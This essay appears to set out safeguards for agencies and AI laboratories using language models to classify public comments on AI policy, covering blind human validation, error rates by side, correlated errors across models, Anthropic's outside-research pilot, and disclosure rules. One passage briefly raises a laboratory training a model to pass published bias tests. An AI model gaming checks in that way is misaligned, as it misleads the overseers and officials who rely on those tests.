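A funding tie, an undisclosed job or a supplier with a stake shows only that distortion was possible. The same is true of Cohere's overlapping roles in Canada's consultation. A result that suits the sponsor is also weak evidence of distortion, because the result may be true. Tran and colleagues make a similar point about regulation, citing the argument that a rule can match an industry's wishes even if the industry has not captured the regulator.

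The Action Plan left out copyright, as some AI companies might have hoped, although nearly all the individual commenters had raised it. But when President Trump announced the plan, he said that copyright enforcement shouldn't hold back innovation, so the government may have understood the public's view and disagreed with it.

Better evidence would come from giving the same comments and the same question to teams with different stakes. Suppose people with no stake label a random sample of the comments and find that 60% of the writers want regulation. If several teams from AI companies report about 50% and several from campaign groups report about 70%, interest is a likely explanation. If the results vary just as much but don't follow the teams' interests, differences in method are the more likely cause. A team's records can also provide evidence. For example, its plan may list ten questions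 when its report covers three, or its drafts may show that it merged two categories after seeing the totals.

We can also compare a published summary with its source. When OSTP released the comments, the White House said they covered topics such as chip manufacturing, model development, workforce training and scientific research. It didn't mention the public's hostility to AI or copyright, which was the subject of almost nine in ten comments according to IFP. The announcement linked to the full set of comments, but these omissions made it misleading in a way that suited a government promoting AI. We can't tell from the announcement whether officials intended this or simply listed the subjects on which they wanted advice.

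## Safeguards for agencies and laboratories

Suppose a government with two official languages asks whether companies should need a licence to sell AI tools to schools. It receives 10,000 comments, 9,000 in English and 1,000 in French. The ministry in charge wants a language model to label each one as for the licence, against it or neither. The table lists eight precautions in the order the ministry would take them.

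| Step | Failure it catches | Failure it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the questions, categories and analysis in advance | Choosing the prompt or category that gives a convenient result | Trial runs that nobody declares | A few days of staff time |
| 2. Have people label a random sample without seeing the model's labels | A reported share that is too high or too low | Mistakes the readers share; people who never commented | 40 hours |
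| 3. Report error rates by side, language and group | Errors that fall mainly on one side | Errors in groups that are tiny or unrecorded | More labels for each small group |
| 4. Run counterfactual tests | Labels that depend on which company or technology a comment names | Errors that affect both versions equally | 40 hours or more |
| 5. Freeze the model version, or relabel old comments after a change | False trends | Changes in how people write | About £50 for relabelling |
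| 6. Send comments on which models disagree to human readers | Ambiguous comments and unclear rules | Mistakes that all the models make | 30 hours |
| 7. Publish counts, prompts and data | A summary that doesn't match the comments | Errors that no outsider looks for | A privacy review |
| 8. Let an outside body check and publish | Results the ministry would rather withhold | Anything the body isn't allowed to see | Money and several weeks |

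The hours assume that one person needs two minutes to read and label a comment. The reading takes about 110 hours in total, compared with 333 hours for one person to read all 10,000 comments. An agency with only a few hundred comments should simply read them all. Nobody appears to have tested all eight steps together on a consultation about AI, but there is evidence for most of them separately.

### Fixing the plan

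The ministry first writes down the exact target ("a licence requirement for AI tools sold to schools"), the labels, the prompt and the results it will publish. It also decides how to count form letters and people who comment twice. Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers to set a minimum accuracy for a model before using it, because a ministry that has already seen the results may be tempted to accept whatever accuracy it got.

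Staff then try out the labelling rules on 100 comments and rewrite any rules that cause disagreement. In one of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised agreement between three human coders from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions, so the ministry should retest its model after each rewrite. The 100 comments can't be part of the later accuracy check, because staff have fitted the rules to them.

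An official can still privately try ten prompts before filing a plan. The ministry should still be able to report an unexpected finding, such as hundreds of comments about exam cheating, as long as it makes clear that the analysis was unplanned.

### Labels from people who haven't seen the model's

For the validation sample, the ministry draws 400 English and 200 French comments at random. French comments make up a third of the sample but a tenth of all comments, so the ministry weights the results accordingly. Two people label each comment in the sample without seeing the model's answer.

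Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how seeing an AI model's suggested labels affects the labels people choose. They had 410 online workers label quotations from community discussions, 200 of them about health and vaccination in New York. On the New York quotations, GPT-4's average F1 score against the workers' majority label was 0.47 when the workers had labelled unaided and 0.79 when they had seen GPT-4's suggestions first, although the suggestions were the same in both cases. The suggestions also changed the findings. Unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while those who had seen suggestions applied it to 19. Specialists might resist suggestions better than online workers.

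Blind labelling may take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people took about 50% longer to label texts from scratch than to correct a model's labels, and the researchers went back to correcting. But Schroeder and colleagues found that workers took longer when they were given suggestions, perhaps because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

Hiring online workers as the blind readers could save money but yield less reliable judgments. Nakamura and colleagues found that 165 online workers agreed with three doctoral students less often than recent language models did.

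### Error rates for each side

In this invented consultation, the model labels 83% of comments correctly and finds that 54% of them support the licence. The blind readers also put support at 54%. A ministry that checked only those two figures would conclude that the model had worked, but it has undercounted the opponents:

| Comments | Supporters the model finds | Opponents the model finds | Opposed, according to the model | Opposed, after correction |
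|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 80% | 26.5% | 30% |
| French | 80% | 65% | 29% | 40% |
| All | 89% | 78% | 26.8% | 31% |

The last column adds the difference between the human and model shares in the sample, as in the earlier example of worried comments. The model mislabels many opponents as neither for nor against, especially in French. Before correction, opposition looks almost equally common in both languages, but the corrected figures show a gap of ten points.

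The margin of error for opposition is about 2.5 points for all comments and 5 points for the French ones. Error rates for smaller groups are much less certain. For each side of each group, the ministry needs about 250 labelled texts to measure a success rate of around 80% to within five points. It can't afford to label that many for every region and age band, so the plan should name the few groups that matter most. The ministry should say which groups it can't check instead of applying the average error rate to them.

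### Testing the model and its updates

The sample shows that the model misses opponents, but not why. A counterfactual test, which changes the company or technology named in a comment, can show whether the name affects the label. People have to label both versions of each comment, so 600 critical comments require 1,200 labels. Adding 600 favourable comments would double that. Few ministries will do this for every consultation, but a central office could run the test once for each model version and share the results.

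The ministry should also record the exact version of the model it used and save the comments, so that it can relabel them if next year's model is different. Relabelling 10,000 comments would cost about £50 at the price the UK government reported for Consult. The ministry can reuse the human labels for the old comments, but it will need people to label a new sample of next year's comments, because the public may write about AI differently by then. Rothschild and colleagues recommend checking a model's performance for as long as the tool is in use.

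### Why several models are not independent witnesses

When three models give the same label, their agreement is strong evidence that the label is correct only if they reached it largely independently. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so a ministry that uses fewer human readers and accepts any label all three models give may accept those mistakes too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much nine models from seven developers add to one another. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. He then estimated how many independent votes the nine were worth:

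effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. In the main test, a majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those.

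Models also often made the same errors on a test of legal knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

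Correlated errors make agreement much less reassuring. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In the licence consultation, 4,600 comments don't support the licence. Suppose each of two models wrongly marks 10% of these as supportive. If their errors were independent, both models would mismark the same 1%, or 46 comments. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, both would mismark the same 4.6%, or 212 comments, and nothing would flag these for a human reader because the models agree.

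Choosing models from different developers offers limited protection against shared errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 would still leave 170 of them. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open models from the same family and from different families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With one method, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. More accurate models may not solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tended to have more errors in common.

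Some evidence favours voting. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covered harmful social media posts about US elections, a vote among three models generally matched people's judgements better than single models did. Five models did slightly worse than three. None of these studies tested stance towards AI, so the correlations could be higher or lower for that task. Voting may be worth trying, but the ministry still needs human labels to find out whether it helped.

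The ministry can find some shared errors without human labels. It can ask each model separately whether "the writer supports the licence" is true and whether "the writer does not support the licence" is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues used this kind of check on factual claims, and it revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. The check can't detect an error when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

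### Reading the comments that divide the models

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. In the more reliable half of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, models disagreed more than three times as much on texts the human coders disagreed about as on texts where the coders were unanimous.

Suppose three models disagree on 900 of the 10,000 comments. One person can read those 900 in 30 hours and correct the labels where the rules give a clear answer. The ministry then has to recalculate its error rates from the final labels, but it can reuse the blind labels.

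Some comments will remain ambiguous, such as "fine by me, if small firms don't have to pay". Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a choice. If 51% of comments clearly support the licence and 5% could reasonably go either way, support is between 51% and 56%. The range reflects this ambiguity but doesn't account for errors in classifying the comments that seemed clear.

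### Publishing the results and the comments

The ministry should publish the number of comments with each label, the error rates, the prompts, the model versions and the original plan. If it also publishes the comments, outsiders can check whether the written summary left out a common complaint.

Job descriptions and personal stories can identify people even without their names, and so can small numbers. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a company reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 medium, so anyone can work out that the remaining one showed high frustration. The ministry should therefore merge very small categories, let approved researchers read the more sensitive comments in a secure setting, and tell people before they write that it may post their comments.

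Publishing the data is a safeguard only if someone examines it. Canada posted its 64,600 answers, but the only published reanalysis seems to be BetaKit's keyword count. An outside body, such as a national statistics office or auditor, could draw its own sample of 600 comments and have people label them. It would need access to the original comments and the right to publish without the ministry's approval, because the ministry could ignore an unwelcome result delivered in private.

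### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

The researchers chose the questions, such as whether people were delegating consequential work to Claude. Anthropic's staff helped adapt them for its analysis tool, and its lawyers and privacy team reviewed the final versions. But Anthropic paid for the analysis. It also chose the researchers, partly because it already had relationships with them and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot.

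Claude, the company's own model, read about 250,000 conversations for each study and answered the researchers' questions about each one. The researchers saw only descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each group, so nobody could check Claude's answers against the original text. The teams first tested their questions on a public collection of chatbot conversations, which they could read. Some questions worked there but produced misleading categories for Claude users' conversations, which were less casual.

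The contracts let Anthropic object on four grounds: user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, confidential business information and research accuracy. If none of these applied, the researchers could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Accuracy is the ground most open to abuse, because a company could call an unwelcome finding inaccurate. Anthropic reports that in the pilot it used this right only to request corrections to how the researchers described its methods.

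Anthropic also had the final say on which results to hand over. It altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study, covering 3% to 4.3% of conversations, and gave a brief reason each time. The Oxford figure excludes one question for which Anthropic withheld all results because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic may well have been right, but the researchers could not check this against the conversations.

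Much of Anthropic's arrangement would suit research on opinion about AI. A company could let outsiders write the interview questions, agree by contract to limit its objections, and publish how much it removed. It could also copy the privacy test, in which a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

The ban on reading the original text shouldn't apply to interviews about AI. People who chat with Claude about an illness haven't agreed to take part in a study, but interviewees can agree to let outside researchers read their interviews. Those researchers could then label a random sample themselves to measure Claude's errors. They could also run another company's model on the same interviews, which the pilot didn't do.

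Anthropic's advice to the researchers is also relevant to opinion surveys. If a question forces Claude to find an attitude in every conversation, Claude will find one. For instance, if asked about a user's attitude to running, it might take a request for book recommendations as a sign of dislike. Anthropic also warns that Claude tends to exaggerate problems when describing conversations, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were protecting its maker. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories that include "none". It hasn't yet decided whether it can expand the pilot, which was slow and expensive.

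### What existing rules require

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making probably wouldn't cover the licence consultation, because sorting comments doesn't decide anyone's case. The directive applies only to systems that help make administrative decisions (Government of Canada, *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*). Rules on privacy, security and information management would still apply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) also asks officials using generative AI to be fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant. A ministry could believe it had followed all six principles without measuring how many opponents its model missed.

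The Secretariat went further than these general principles when it used Copilot for its own AI strategy. Staff reviewed Copilot's output and labelled it as AI-generated, according to the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*. The strategy estimates that the team's uses of AI saved about three weeks of work in total, but does not address accuracy.

UK central government bodies must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). The Incubator for AI published a record for *Consult*, a tool for sorting comments, in May 2025, though a department could argue that such a tool does neither. The record describes each stage of the process and reports that the tool agreed with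 a senior adviser on about 85% of responses when judging whether they were for or against a proposal. Agreement on themes was 62%, compared with 70% to 73% for two human reviewers.

This is far more than Canada's industry ministry disclosed, but gaps remain. The 85% isn't broken down by side. Under "model version", the Incubator gave the version of the interface, which doesn't identify the exact model. It also answered "No" when asked whether an external supplier was involved, although Consult was using OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud service at the time. Someone checking for a supplier's conflict of interest would find this only in the technical section. The record covers the tool in general, so it can't show how well Consult would handle comments about AI.

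In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether commenters support or oppose a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses it to detect commenters' sentiment. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* explains that the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to use reasoned decision-making when they write rules. This general duty gives agencies a reason to keep good records, but it doesn't set a standard for labelling errors. More detailed advice may follow. According to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions*, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which recommends improvements to agency procedures, has asked for views on how agencies process comments.

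The survey profession's rules come closest to covering this use of AI. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended in June, requires researchers to disclose who paid for a study, which tasks AI performed and how people checked the results. If AI coded the answers, researchers must name the platform and give the rules it followed. They should also share anonymised data on request, though they may wait up to a year. They should consider whether readily available AI tools could identify the participants. The code reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people.

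However, the code is stricter about human coders than about AI. Researchers who use human coders must report any agreement scores they calculated. Those who use AI must describe how they checked it, but the code doesn't explicitly require the error rate. They can also state that the information is unknown or unavailable. A pollster could therefore comply with the code and leave readers unable to correct any of the percentages. The code also doesn't require researchers to publish a plan in advance or give outsiders the right to check their work.

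People who write such standards can also have a stake in them. The task force led by Rothschild and Marlar included employees of Microsoft and Meta, alongside people from Pew, Gallup, universities and the US Census Bureau. The report lists the members' employers on its first page, and its advice not to let models alone judge other models does little to benefit companies that sell models.

### Duties of an agency and a laboratory

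An agency controls the consultation, so it should be responsible for the plan, the blind sample and the published counts. Rothschild and colleagues recommend stating who is responsible for oversight and how they made their decisions. An agency should also declare its supplier's interest in the subject. For a consultation on AI, it could rerun the analysis with a model from another company. This would show whether the result depends on the supplier, but not whether both models share an error.

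An agency has to consider what people wrote as well as count their comments. If one teacher points out that the licence would ban a reading aid for blind pupils, that deserves an answer even if nobody else mentions it. The UK record for Consult acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about whether officials who use AI will still read and consider every response properly. Measuring the AI's error rate doesn't resolve those concerns, so officials should at least read the comments that fit no theme and a random sample of the rest.

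Unlike an agency, a laboratory that sells the model can keep old versions available for several years and announce changes before they take effect. It can also run the counterfactual tests on each new version, publish how the model labels complaints about the laboratory and its rivals, and state whether the model's hidden instructions name its maker. Agencies should still repeat a few of these tests, because a laboratory might train a model to pass the published ones.

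A laboratory that measures opinion about AI needs stricter rules because it has a stake in the results and controls the AI system used to measure them. Before collecting any answers, it should commit to publishing the results for every question and let outsiders choose at least some of the questions. People it doesn't employ should label the validation sample. An agency can ask its national auditor to check its work, but a laboratory has no equivalent, so its contract with outside researchers should guarantee their right to read the answers and publish what they find.
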